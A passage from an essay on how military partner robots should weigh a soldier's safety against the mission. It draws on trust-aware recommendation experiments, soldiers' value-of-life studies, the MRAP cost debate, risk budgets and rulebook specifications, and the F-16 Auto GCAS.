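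Strawser's other conditions may prevent that result. One is that an order must not make the world worse, and leaving a man much more likely to die for the sake of a photograph arguably does. But to apply this condition, the commander has to compare the mission's benefit with the risk to the partner, and the principle includes no method for doing so.

Strawser also says that leaders must protect someone engaged in a justified act "to the greatest extent possible", so long as this does not interfere with acting justly. A supporter of the partner-first rule could argue that turning back with a wounded man is hardly unjust. But Strawser derives this duty from the principle, and he was discussing drones, which keep the pilot out of danger while still carrying out the mission, rather than a robot that protects someone by giving up the mission.

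The Israeli military's ethical code is similarly ambiguous. It calls human life a supreme value, yet lets soldiers endanger themselves and their comrades as far as the mission requires. *The Most Moral Army in the World* cites a critic who concludes that human life, supposedly the highest value, "is subordinate to the success of the military mission". An engineer given the code's wording as a requirement could build either a mission-first or a partner-first robot and claim to have followed it.

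A strict partner-first ranking also gives absurd results. The partner is nearly always safest at base, so a robot that put his safety above everything else would advise him not to set out. Supporters of the rule must therefore accept some risk, and how much they accept will presumably depend on what the mission is for.

### Accepting a commander's judgement but not a machine's

The objection to a machine's judgement is partly about consent. Lin and colleagues discuss a semi-autonomous South African cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14. They ask whether commanders should tell soldiers about such risks, and whether consent matters if a soldier cannot refuse an order. In their view, soldiers have no general right to safety from their own side's weapons, though commanders must minimise the danger.

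That answer fits a malfunction better than a robot that leaves a wounded man because somebody set it to. Soldiers do not choose their commanders either, and they have to obey a replacement they have never met. But a soldier can reasonably expect that some person has weighed his life against the task and can explain the decision. Kasher and Yadlin say the state gives its answer to the soldier through his commanders. The objection is much weaker if the commander approved the robot's setting, because the robot is then applying his judgement. It still holds if an engineer chose the setting and no commander saw it.

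Even then it does not favour putting the partner first, because a robot that carries a wounded soldier back to base while he shouts at it to deliver the blood also overrules him. Designers could let a conscious partner send the robot on with its mission, since some soldiers would choose to. But commanders should not make this the default on the assumption that a brave soldier would agree. Kasher and Yadlin make a similar point about Israeli soldiers who volunteered to risk their lives to spare civilians. They argue that praising soldiers for going beyond their duty does not make such acts a duty.

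Soldiers may also reasonably refuse protection they do not understand. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal presented a hypothetical case to military, legal, technical and ethics experts. In it, exhausted Dutch troops expected an attack on their camp and could either guard it themselves, at high risk, or rely on a swarm of armed Danish ground robots. The Dutch staff did not know what would make the robots fire their lasers. All four groups of experts rejected the robots as the case described them, although the robots would have kept the soldiers inside the camp. Some experts wanted years of training with the system before using it, while others would have accepted test reports and other data from a trusted ally.

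### Setting the order for each operation

The third position holds that only what a mission achieves can justify the risk it imposes. Missions achieve very different things, so no single order of priorities suits them all. The commander should therefore set the priorities for each operation, within limits he cannot change. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend something similar for rules on the use of force, with designers building in core rules based on the law of war and mission command adding rules for each mission.

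| Mission | Mission first | Partner first | Order set for the operation | What would reverse that last answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol | Goes on | Carries him back | Carries him back | The road is the only route for a convoy about to leave |
| Blood for twenty wounded | Goes on | Carries him back | Goes on | Another robot with blood is close behind |
| Warning to a battalion | Goes on | Carries him back | Goes on | A messenger has already reached the battalion |

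The blood delivery is the closest case. If a second robot with blood is twenty minutes behind, the first may save only 0.1 of a life by going on, less than the 0.25 lost by leaving the partner, so it should carry him back. Two officers who agree about the value of every life could still disagree here if one doubts that the second robot will get through. In the battalion case, going on saves so many more lives than turning back that no plausible error in the figures would change the decision, and anyone who still wants the robot to turn back probably objects to adding up lives at all.

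Kasher and Yadlin give a serious reason to distrust priorities that vary between operations. Writing about soldiers who take risks to spare civilians, they thought it ludicrous that the state's answer to a soldier should depend on his commander's personal taste in values. They wanted one principle that binds everyone, with room for differences of professional judgement. The same distinction can work for a robot. The armed service would decide how much weight a partner's life gets against other lives, and the highest risk a commander may impose on his own authority. The commander would supply the facts, such as how many people are wounded and when the next robot leaves. He would have less freedom than "set the order for each operation" might suggest, but the weight given to a soldier's life would not fall when the soldier moved to another company.

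Commanders may also exaggerate, because most think their own mission is urgent. If every patrol goes out on the setting meant for a battalion in danger, the third position becomes the first in practice. The service could check whether this happens by recording the settings and comparing them with what each mission turned out to involve.

A mission's purpose can also change on the way. If a patrol robot photographs the enemy preparing an ambush, it now has a warning to deliver. But it may not recognise what it has photographed, and with the radios jammed, only its partner can tell it. If he is unconscious, the robot will follow the setting it left with. Most missions are probably more like a routine patrol than the delivery of a warning, so carrying the partner back seems the better default.

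### What designers owe under any order

Some duties to the partner apply whichever priority the commander chooses. In *Building a Better WarBot*, the philosopher Sparrow argues that a robot must be safe to fight alongside, and at least as safe as a crewed system that does a comparable job equally well. He considers robots "ethically mandated where possible" for bomb disposal and mine clearance. This standard protects the partner but does not always put him first. A crewed truck might also have driven on with the blood, and the robot would meet the standard if it left the partner no worse off than the truck would have.

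Sparrow also describes how robots can endanger soldiers. Soldiers will walk across a minefield if they believe a robot has cleared it. A commander may send people to recover an expensive robot, and Sparrow suspects this had already happened with Predator drones, which cost more than $4.5 million each. Leaders may begin an operation expecting robots to finish it, then have to send in soldiers when the robots fail.

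His minefield example matters especially for a partner-first robot. If the robot stops clearing mines to carry its wounded partner away, the next platoon may assume the lane is safe. Any robot that can abandon a task should therefore report when it does so, and mark where it stopped in case the radio is down.

Better engineering helps, but Sparrow warns of trade-offs. A more capable robot fails less often, but it costs more, so commanders have more reason to risk people to recover it. They may also send it on more ambitious missions. A cheap robot is easier to abandon but more likely to break down and leave soldiers to finish the work. Sparrow holds designers partly responsible if a design error kills soldiers on their own side, and he wants the design process to show who is responsible for each function.

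Lin and colleagues consider several ways to decide when a risk is acceptable, including each person's own judgement, the view of a reasonable member of the relevant community, and evidence and expert testimony. They favour evidence, and infer that designers must first test robots extensively away from people. They would allow deployment once testing shows that a robot's mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. That is a sensible standard for mistakes, but it does not cover a robot that leaves its partner because its settings require it to. Such a robot has made no mistake, and reliability testing cannot show whether the setting was right.

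### Civilians as a limit on both orders

Either priority can shift danger onto civilians. A mission-first robot might drive through a crowded market at full speed, and an armed partner-first robot might shoot at anything that moves near the soldier. The law of war forbids the worst of these actions, but people disagree about how much extra danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians.

In a 2005 paper on fighting terrorism, Kasher and Yadlin ranked a state's duty to protect its soldiers' lives below its duty to civilians in territory it effectively controls, but above its duty to uninvolved civilians in territory it does not. *The ethics of fighting terror and the priority of citizens* (2005) objected to this ranking. Margalit and Walzer responded in 2009 that an army should take as much care around the other side's civilians as it would around its own citizens, a guideline that *Three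 Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* criticises. Margalit and Walzer clarified in their reply to Avineri, Sternhell and colleagues that a state owes some things, such as health care, only to its own citizens.

The disagreement is partly about what warnings achieve. In The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin pointed to the leaflets and more than 150,000 phone calls Israel used to warn people in Gaza during its 2008–09 operation there. After such efforts, they argued, a state has no justification for endangering its troops to protect the civilians who remain. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are old or sick, fear looters or have nowhere to go. Soldiers therefore have to find out who is still there, which will probably put them at risk. Better figures on how many people stay after a warning would not settle the moral question of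 whether a soldier should risk his life for them.

The two sides agree that the mission may go ahead. Walzer asks soldiers to accept "some risk" for civilians, provided it does not endanger the mission. Kasher and Yadlin object that this is too vague to guide an army, and that separating fighters from their neighbours before an attack loses the element of surprise, which nearly always affects the mission. They would instead ask whether a risk is justified or excessive. This test is hardly more precise, but it requires someone to give reasons for the limit.

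A robot can remove part of the conflict, because it can check whether a family is still inside without endangering a soldier. Olsthoorn makes a similar point about drones. Some 500 civilians died in the 1999 Kosovo war while NATO lost nobody, and one military ethicist observed that aircraft would have bombed more accurately if they had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. A drone can fly low and slowly without risking a crew. But checking takes time and may warn the enemy, so much of the risk shifts from the soldier to the mission. If the robot cannot tell a family from a group of gunmen, a soldier still has to look, and the original conflict remains.

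The limit on civilian harm should also stay separate from the weight on the partner's life. Kasher and Yadlin count reduced risk to soldiers as part of the military advantage when they judge whether civilian harm is proportionate. If an armed robot's software did the same, an engineer who raised the partner's weight would also raise the number of civilian deaths the software allowed. A constraint, meaning a limit the robot may not cross whatever the gain, avoids this, but somebody still has to choose the limit. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot may kill one high-ranking enemy if five civilians will die as well, and note that nobody has put precise numbers on such rules. Even an unarmed robot needs some numbers like these, for example a maximum speed for driving past people on the road when it is carrying blood.

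## Putting a number on risk to the partner

In the building search, the engineer who set the software to recommend the armoured robot only above a 10% chance of a gunman also decided how much time saved would justify a soldier's death. When the chance is exactly 10%, going in without the robot saves about 15 seconds and, if one in five encounters with a gunman is fatal, carries a 2% risk of death. Over fifty such buildings, the team would save about twelve and a half minutes and lose one soldier on average.

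Any robot that weighs time against danger uses an exchange rate of this kind, even if no document mentions it. Anyone can calculate the rate by finding the level of danger at which the robot's advice changes from "go in" to "wait". A rule to wait for armour at every door also implies a rate, because it treats saving 15 seconds as never worth even the slightest risk. An army can decide only whether somebody states the rate and takes responsibility for it.

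### From two weights to a threshold

Bhat and colleagues expressed the rate as a pair of weights. Their software scores each building like this:

reward = −(health weight × health lost) − (time weight × time lost)

The weights add up to one, so raising one lowers the other. In the simulation, meeting a threat without the armoured robot reduced health by 10 units but took no time. Deploying the robot took 10 units of time and gave complete protection.

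Let p be the chance of a threat inside. Sending the armoured robot always costs 10 × the time weight. Going in without it costs, on average, 10 × p × the health weight. Armour is the better choice when

10 × p × health weight > 10 × time weight, which means p > time weight ÷ health weight.

The table applies this to several weights. Its last column also assumes that a deployment takes 15 seconds and that one meeting in five is fatal.

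| Health weight | Time weight | Armour recommended when the chance of a threat exceeds | Delay accepted to save one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 (never) | 1 minute 15 seconds |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.67 | just under 2 minutes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.43 | about 3 minutes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | about 11 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 2 hours |

With equal weights of 0.5, the soldier never gets armour, because the two options only tie even when a gunman is certainly inside. An official who saw those weights in a specification might wrongly suppose that the soldier gets armour about half the time.

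Changes to the health weight also have a larger effect near the top of its range. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds well under a minute to the delay the software will accept for a life, while moving it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds nearly two hours. The Michigan students stated their preference on a slider between saving health and saving time. A commander using the same slider could easily set a delay that is wrong by a factor of ten.

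The effect of a weight also depends on the size of the losses it multiplies. In the experiment with students, an unprotected threat took 5 health points and a deployment took about 15 seconds of a 25-minute mission, or 1% of the time. The researchers scored performance in percentages of health and time remaining. If the soldier starts with 100 points, a threat takes 5% of health and a deployment 1% of time, so with equal weights the robot should provide armour at any building with more than a 20% chance of a threat. With a weight of 0.5, the robot would therefore protect the soldier fairly often here, though it never does so in the simulation, so a commander needs to see the threshold rather than the weights.

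The formula treats each building on its own. The full software also plans ahead, because its advice now affects how much the soldier will trust it later. Its recommendation can therefore differ from the one the threshold alone would give.

### Learning the weights from the partner's choices

Software can estimate a soldier's weights from his choices instead of asking him for them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Bhat and colleagues start with a range of possible health weights and a probability for each. They assume a person follows advice with a probability equal to his trust, which runs from 0 to 1. Otherwise he decides for himself and usually picks the option his own weights favour. After every building, the software raises the probability of the weights that fit his choice and lowers the probability of the others.

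Suppose the software starts with only two possible health weights for a soldier, 0.5 and 0.9, and gives each a probability of 50%. The soldier's trust in the software is 0.5. At a building with a 30% chance of a threat, the software advises him to go in, but he sends for the armoured robot. A soldier with a weight of 0.5 would hardly ever do that, so under the researchers' formula the probability that his weight is 0.9 rises to about 97%. If he had gone in, the probability that his weight is 0.5 would have risen only to about 63%, because he might have followed the advice out of trust.

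The software's estimate of a partner's priorities therefore improves most when he overrules its advice. If he trusted the software completely, he would follow any advice, and his choices would reveal nothing about how he weighs the mission against his own safety. The method can also mistake a soldier's knowledge for a preference. If he sends for armour because he saw a curtain move, the software will treat his choice as evidence of caution, not as information about the building.

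### What copying the partner achieved

Bhat and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated people. When threats were present at 30% of buildings, a mismatch between the person's weights and the robot's did little harm to trust. At 70%, a cautious person paired with a risk-taking robot lost a lot of trust in it. Even with matching weights, trust stayed low when both were extremely cautious, because the robot's choices were based on armour's average benefit, but the person judged armour by the result at each building. Usually nobody was inside, so the wait seemed wasted.

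The researchers then tested 24 Michigan students. Each student completed three missions of 40 buildings, 23 of them with threats, and used a different version of the software each time without knowing which. The first version assumed that the student shared its weights. The second estimated the student's weights to predict the student's behaviour, but based its advice on its own weights. The third adopted the student's weights. After every building, the students rated their trust on a slider.

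| What the software did | Average trust | Trust after the last building | Workload score | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not learn the student's weights | 0.42 | 0.33 | 38.2 | 45.9 |
| Learned them but kept its own | 0.45 | 0.35 | 39.8 | 49.1 |
| Learned and adopted them | 0.65 | 0.64 | 31.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust and workload were statistically significant, but those in performance were not. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the students made much the same choices whatever the software advised, because they could see the drone's reading and the search times. If so, copying the students' weights mainly made the advice agree with what they were going to do anyway. The students found this less tiring and believed they were doing better.

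The performance score could not have shown whether copying served a commander, because it used each student's own stated weights. If a search ended with 40% of the soldier's health and 60% of the time remaining, the score would be 56 for a student with a health weight of 0.2 and 44 for one with a health weight of 0.8. A commander who cared about the soldier would want to know the soldier's remaining health.

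The copying software may also have been compared with weak alternatives. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) describes a 12-student pilot in which the other two versions took their weights from a starting estimate that treated every health weight as equally likely. That estimate averages 0.5, and most people give the soldier's health a higher weight. If the larger study set the weights the same way, it compared copying with a robot whose priorities few participants would have chosen.

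The 30-student experiment by Bhat and Shi, in which the software began with a good estimate of people's preferences, supports this suspicion. Average trust did not differ significantly between the three versions (0.73, 0.71 and 0.72). The students were less willing to rely on the copying version (3.70 on a seven-point scale) than on the one that learned nothing (4.34). The researchers think small changes in the copying version's weights may have made it less predictable. So a fixed weight, which an official can sign for, earned as much trust as a personal one when it was chosen with some knowledge of the people involved.

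### Whether to copy the partner at all

Some partners have weights that no robot should adopt. A very cautious soldier would wait for armour at all 40 buildings, which adds ten minutes to a search with a 25-minute limit. If the robot adopted a reckless soldier's weights, it would stop advising him to wait, which is the advice he most needs. A tired soldier may skip the armour near the end to finish sooner, and the software would then lower its estimate of how much he values his health and recommend going in without armour at the next door.

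Bhat and colleagues warn against copying an extremely cautious person, because both performance and trust may suffer. They suggest a middle ground between the person's weights and the robot's, but do not say where it lies. Bhat and Shi also describe simulations by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot that acted on its estimate of what a person wanted did better than one that followed an imperfectly rational person's orders exactly. This approach helps with the tired soldier, whose earlier choices show that he normally waits, but not when the soldier knows exactly what he wants and his commander wants something else.

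Soldiers' own decisions about pay and danger give a further reason for caution. *The Heterogeneous Value of a Statistical Life* (Greenberg, Greenstone and colleagues, 2021) studied 430,000 American soldiers who decided between 2002 and 2010 whether to re-enlist. The value of a statistical life is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. A $1,000 bonus raised re-enlistment by 0.46 percentage points, and an extra 1-in-1,000 chance of dying over four years lowered it by about 0.26 points. About $565 therefore offset the extra risk for one soldier, or $565,000 across a thousand soldiers, among whom one more would be expected to die. The paper's average estimates ranged from $500,000 to $900,000, at most about a tenth of typical American civilian figures.

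The average combines very different values. At a four-year risk of 8 deaths per 1,000, men in combat jobs valued a life at $370,000 and men in other jobs at $2.8 million. Among the men in combat jobs, the figure rose from $180,000 at a risk of 1 per 1,000 to about $2 million at 24 per 1,000.

If infantrymen have the same attitude when they enter a building, a robot that copies its partner would give the least protection to the soldiers in most danger. Weights it learned on quiet streets would also be too low when the fighting got worse. Re-enlisting is a different decision from entering a building, and these soldiers earned only about $30,000 a year, so a bonus may have mattered more to them than to the average worker. The dollar amounts should not go into a robot. But a soldier's willingness to accept danger for little money does not entitle the army to value his life at that price. Kasher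 and Yadlin made a similar argument about volunteers.

A partner's choices are better evidence for smaller adjustments. The robot could learn from a soldier's choices that he likes to wait a little longer, adjust within the range his commander allows, and tell the soldier what it changed.

### What armies have paid to save a life

Armies also put a price on soldiers' lives when they buy equipment. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2011) examines the US Army's replacement of light patrol vehicles with medium-armoured ones, and later of many of those with heavy ones. It uses monthly records from about a fifth of the Army battalions in one theatre, over 71 months. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) identifies the theatre as Iraq and the heavy vehicles as MRAPs (mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles),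 on which the Pentagon had spent at least $45 billion.

Replacing 100 light vehicles with medium ones cost about $561,000 a month. At $7.5 million per life, a common American valuation at the time, the replacement had to save one life roughly every 13 months to be worth its cost. Rohlfs and Sullivan estimated that each life saved in infantry units cost between $1.1 million and $24.6 million. They preferred the three estimates that compared each unit with itself over time: $1.1 million, $1.8 million and $9.1 million. In a public essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they gave the cost as "around $1 million to $2 million", omitting the higher estimates.

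The heavy vehicles cost about $435,000 more than the medium ones over three years and, by Rohlfs and Sullivan's estimates, saved few if any further lives. That result depends on when the vehicles arrived, because units with heavy ones had casualties on about a quarter as many days as units with medium ones. When Rohlfs and Sullivan made a rough adjustment for this, the cost per life saved fell to between $1.4 million and $4.1 million, well within their limit. The same armour was a bad purchase in a quiet month but might have been a good one in a violent month, a difference that a single weight for a whole war would also hide.

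Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps who had campaigned for MRAPs, rejected the analysis. He told Breaking Defense that for every four or five soldiers killed by bombs in armoured Humvees, one died in MRAPs attacked with similar bombs, a ratio he took from the Pentagon's inspector general. In *Incomplete Rohlfs--Sullivan Analysis of the Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (2013), he objected that the economists had not compared how well the vehicles survived attacks or looked at what had killed the soldiers.

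In *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) accepted that an MRAP is safer when a bomb goes off, but replied that soldiers in safer vehicles may take more risks and insurgents may switch to attacking soldiers on foot, so only a unit's total deaths show the full effect. They also conceded that the Army's records had missed some early MRAPs, though they thought the number was small. Gayl agrees that the enemy adapted but believes the vehicles reduced the number of attacks.

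Both kinds of evidence are useful for judging a robot. Gayl's ratio corresponds to how well the armoured robot protects a soldier who meets a gunman. The economists' method would show whether fewer soldiers died once squads had adjusted to having the robot, for example by searching more buildings because they felt safer. The economists' estimates are too imprecise to settle the argument over MRAPs, but their question is the right one for anyone setting a weight.

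Some people refuse to name any figure. *The MRAP*, an article on the dispute, quotes John Urias, president of the manufacturer Oshkosh Defense, as saying of an American life, "It's priceless." A robot programmed to apply this literally would have a time weight of zero, so the soldier would have to wait at every door.

Past spending is a poor guide because armies have not been consistent. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *Reducing Risks in Wartime*, estimated the value of a soldier's life implied by the US Army's choices in the Second World War. In 2009 dollars, it was between zero and $0.5 million for infantrymen and between $2 million and $6 million for armoured troops. If the Army was weighing costs against lives, as these figures assume, it valued armoured troops at least four times as highly as infantrymen, and it is hard to imagine an official approving that difference today.

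### A number from the commander

Even with an agreed dollar value for risk to the partner, the robot could not calculate how long to wait without also having a value for each minute of delay. That value depends on the operation, so the commander has to set it.

In the building search, delay leaves a convoy exposed after dark. Suppose the commander's staff estimate that each extra minute causes an average of 0.001 deaths in the convoy. Waiting 15 seconds at a door for the armoured robot then causes 0.00025 expected deaths. If one in five meetings with a gunman is fatal, the robot is worth waiting for whenever the chance of a gunman exceeds 1 in 800, which in practice probably means at every building. If the convoy is already under fire and each minute causes 0.1 expected deaths, the threshold rises to 12.5%. The engineer's 10% threshold would have been about right in that emergency, but it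 is far too high for an ordinary evening.

This calculation needs no dollar value, but it adds up lives across people, which some philosophers reject. It also works only when delay leads to deaths. If delay instead lets an enemy gun crew get away, the commander has to judge directly how much danger to his soldier the crew's capture justifies.

A general level such as "moderate risk" is too vague for this purpose, since even the "remote" band in MIL-STD-882E covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. A commander could instead look at a few example buildings and say where he would wait. His staff could convert his answers into a threshold and give it to him in minutes per life. If the figure startles him, he should change the threshold before the patrol leaves.

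### Small risks over a campaign

A risk that a commander would accept for one building can add up to an intolerable risk over a tour. Suppose the software sends the soldier in without armour only when his chance of dying is 1 in 10,000, which is much stricter than any row in the table. If he enters 40 such buildings in each search and takes part in 100 searches, his chance of being killed is about 33%. In the worst period that Greenberg and colleagues report, the death rate for American infantrymen was 24.6 per 1,000 over four years, or about 2.5%.

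Larger risks use up a reasonable allowance almost at once. The Air Force Times opinion article *Why troops in combat jobs should get higher danger pay than others* (2024) puts the extra fatality rate for Americans who deploy in combat jobs at 181 per 100,000. If an unprotected entry carries a 4% chance of meeting a gunman, and one such meeting in five is fatal, that single entry adds a risk of death of 800 per 100,000.

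The weighted score does not account for this accumulation. In the student experiment, the soldier lost 5 points for every threat he met without armour. Meeting all 23 threats that way would lose him 115 points, more than the 100 he presumably started with, yet the formula deducts the same amount for the wound that kills him as for the first.

Research on civilian work suggests that planning further ahead can help. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (2026) compares software that plans two steps ahead with software that plans over a long horizon. In some cases, workers' health and trust improved at first under both, but later declined under the two-step software. The long-horizon software got a better total score for most types of worker. Construction workers don't face an enemy, so this supports only the general point that advice can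 look sound at each step and still do harm over time.

For soldiers, the simplest remedy is to keep a running total of the risk each has taken on the robot's advice and to limit that total for the whole tour. The total has to follow the soldier when he changes robots or units, or the next robot will start his count at zero. Rotating soldiers through the job would not lower the expected number of deaths unless the team also used the armour more often.

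## Writing the priorities into the robot's software

A commander's order to protect the soldier and finish the search on time can be programmed in more than one way. One engineer might have the robot minimize a weighted sum of danger and delay. Another might have it consider delay only when two plans are equally safe. Both engineers would have followed the order, but their robots could go to different buildings.

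Suppose a drone has scanned all 40 buildings in a search. Twenty look almost empty, with a 0.2% chance of a gunman in each. Twelve are doubtful, at 5%, and eight are dangerous, at 40%. If one in five encounters with a gunman is fatal, walking in without armour carries a 0.04% risk of death at an almost empty building, 1% at a doubtful one and 8% at a dangerous one. Using the armoured robot removes that risk and takes 15 seconds per building. The rest of the work takes 17 of the 25 minutes, which leaves eight minutes for the armoured robot, enough for 32 buildings.

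### Four ways to write the instruction

The Michigan software scored its options with a weighted sum. In that form, the engineer's 10% threshold becomes:

cost = expected deaths + 0.08 × minutes spent on armour

At that rate, 15 seconds counts as much as a 2% risk of death. The software sends armour to the eight dangerous buildings, which takes two minutes. The soldier has about a 12% chance of dying in the other 32 buildings, while six spare minutes go unused. The formula gives every minute the same weight, even a spare one, and sets no limit on the total risk.

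A strict ranking has no weights. With the partner first, the rule is:

keep only the plans with the lowest risk to the soldier, then choose the fastest of them

Armour therefore goes into all 40 buildings. That takes ten minutes, and the search finishes two minutes late. If time comes first, armour never goes in, and the soldier has about a 55% chance of dying.

A constraint caps the danger instead:

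choose the fastest plan whose total risk of death is no more than 1%

The engineer still has to divide that 1%, known as a risk budget, among the buildings. If he spreads it evenly over 40 independent buildings, the allowance x for each must satisfy (1 − x)⁴⁰ = 0.99, so x is about 0.025%. The risk exceeds that even in the almost empty buildings, so the software sends armour to all 40 and the soldier takes none of the risk his commander allowed. If the software pools the budget instead, it can use 0.8% across the 20 almost empty buildings and send armour to the other 20. This plan takes five minutes and stays within the same 1% cap.

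Pooling still exposes the soldier to a 0.8% risk to finish three minutes early. A constraint does nothing to reduce his risk further once it is below the cap. It also fails when every option is above the cap. If the soldier is under fire and each way out carries at least a 3% risk of death, the software has no permitted plan, and its next action depends on what the engineer wrote for that case.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a fourth form for the self-driving cars of a company called nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them, and each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. One plan is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule that ranks higher. Leaving aside limits on harm to civilians, which would come above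 everything here, a rulebook for the search might be:

1. Keep the soldier's total risk of death at or below 1%.
2. Search every building within 25 minutes.
3. Make the soldier's risk as low as possible.
4. Spare the armoured robot.

The software satisfies the first rule by sending armour to the 20 riskier buildings. This leaves three minutes to spare before the deadline, so the software follows the third rule and also sends armour to 12 of the almost empty buildings. The search ends exactly on time, and the soldier's risk falls to about 0.3%.

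| Form | Buildings with armour | Time on armour | Soldier's chance of dying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 10% threshold | 8 | 2 minutes | 12% |
| Strict ranking, partner first | 40 | 10 minutes (2 late) | 0 |
| Strict ranking, time first | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| 1% cap, split evenly | 40 | 10 minutes (2 late) | 0 |
| 1% cap, pooled | 20 | 5 minutes | 0.8% |
| Rulebook | 32 | 8 minutes | 0.3% |

The rulebook does best here partly because its author knew about the deadline and wrote it in. It also handles the case of the soldier under fire, because it picks the plan that exceeds the cap by the least. But a rulebook need not rank every rule against every other. If the army did not rank meeting the deadline against protecting the armoured robot, the software could not choose between finishing a minute late and finishing on time with a wrecked robot. An engineer would have to add a tie-breaker,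 and so rank the two goals himself.

Rulebooks are practical when several people set priorities, because Censi and colleagues worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. For instance, a company could add a rule about avoiding a certain street, ranked below all the others, without weakening the soldier's protection. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) later used such rankings to control simulated cars, which relaxed the lowest-ranked rules first when they could not satisfy them all. The same method can check after a drive whether the car could have taken a path that violated the ranking less. Investigators could run a similar check on the robot's path after a search in which a soldier died.

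### Why a strict ranking needs a tolerance

Suppose the drone estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a building holds a gunman, and the soldier's risk of dying there is one in five million. The convoy waiting for the search to finish is under fire and losing an average of 0.1 lives a minute, so the 15 seconds for armour would mean an average of 0.025 more deaths, or 125,000 times the soldier's risk. Strict partner-first software sends the armour anyway, because the convoy affects the choice only if the soldier's risk is exactly equal under both plans. Exact ties hardly ever occur when a sensor reports probabilities to several decimal places, so the lower goals in the specification almost never affect what the robot does.

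The usual fix is to add a tolerance, so that the software treats two plans as tied if their risks differ by less than a set amount. With a tolerance of 0.05%, the plans with and without armour tie at the almost empty buildings, so the software chooses the faster one.

Engineers can get this wrong by having the software compare options in pairs, choosing the faster one if their risks are within a set tolerance of each other and the safer one otherwise. Suppose the soldier can wait 15 seconds for armour at no risk, have the drone look again for five seconds at a 0.04% risk, or walk straight in at a 0.08% risk. The second look beats waiting for armour because it is faster and the difference in risk is within the tolerance. Walking in beats the second look for the same reason. But waiting for armour beats walking in, because their risks differ by more than the tolerance. Each option loses to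 one of the others, so the software's choice depends on the order in which it compares them. Measuring every option against the safest one avoids this.

The other mistake is to apply the tolerance to each building separately. If each of the 40 buildings carried a 0.04% risk, the software would ignore all of those risks, and the soldier's risk over the whole search would reach about 1.6%. The tolerance has to cover the whole search. It then works just like the 1% cap as long as the safest plan carries no risk. If the armoured robot burns out, the two differ again, because the cap may rule out every remaining plan, while the tolerance is measured from the safest plan still available and so always allows at least one. A designer could use the cap to express the risk the commander accepted, and the tolerance to choose a plan once the cap is impossible to keep.

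### Keeping a risk budget honest

Pooling works best when the software has readings for all the buildings before the soldier reaches the first. If the drone scans them one at a time, software that uses the pool freely on the early buildings will have nothing left for the later ones, so it needs to reserve a share for buildings not yet scanned.

After the soldier has come safely through the 20 almost empty buildings, the software has to keep the 0.8% deducted from the budget, even though that danger is behind him. Restoring the budget after every building would defeat the cap, because the software could then accept a 1% risk forty times, which gives the soldier about a 33% chance of dying.

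Gunmen who work together may occupy neighbouring buildings, so the risks in different buildings are not independent. Even so, adding up the separate risks never understates the total if each figure is right. A biased sensor is a much more serious problem. If the drone cannot see through thick walls, and the true chance of a gunman in each "almost empty" building is 2%, the soldier's total risk across them is nearly 8%, but the software still reports 0.8%.

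### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16 fighter carries software with a published priority order. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, takes over when a pilot is about to fly a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because he has blacked out in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, reports that crashes the system could have prevented killed 14 F-16 pilots and destroyed 17 aircraft between 2000 and 2013. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which is no help to someone unconscious. Suplisson gives the design criteria in order of priority:

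1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The software continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer. As long as the path stays clear, the software does nothing. If the path would hit the buffer, the autopilot waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft clears the terrain. At low speeds, when the aircraft cannot pull that hard, the software allows for a gentler climb, down to 2 g.

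The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details* describes an open-source version for less powerful aircraft and gives more detail on the calculation. The software predicts a series of points along the escape path and draws a circle around each to allow for error in the aircraft's position. It looks up the height of the highest ground inside each circle, then adds a buffer, usually a couple of hundred feet, to allow for processing delay and errors in the map, the prediction and the aircraft's position. If any predicted point is lower than this total, the path is unsafe.

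The open-source version evaluates a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right, because a small aircraft may be unable to clear a mountain that it could fly around. It waits until all three paths have become unsafe, then flies the one that stayed safe longest. It also checks its sensors before taking over. If the sensor that measures the aircraft's attitude (its tilt relative to the horizon) has failed, the software does not take over, because it might pull the aircraft into the ground. It also does not take over during a landing.

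### Why avoiding the ground comes last

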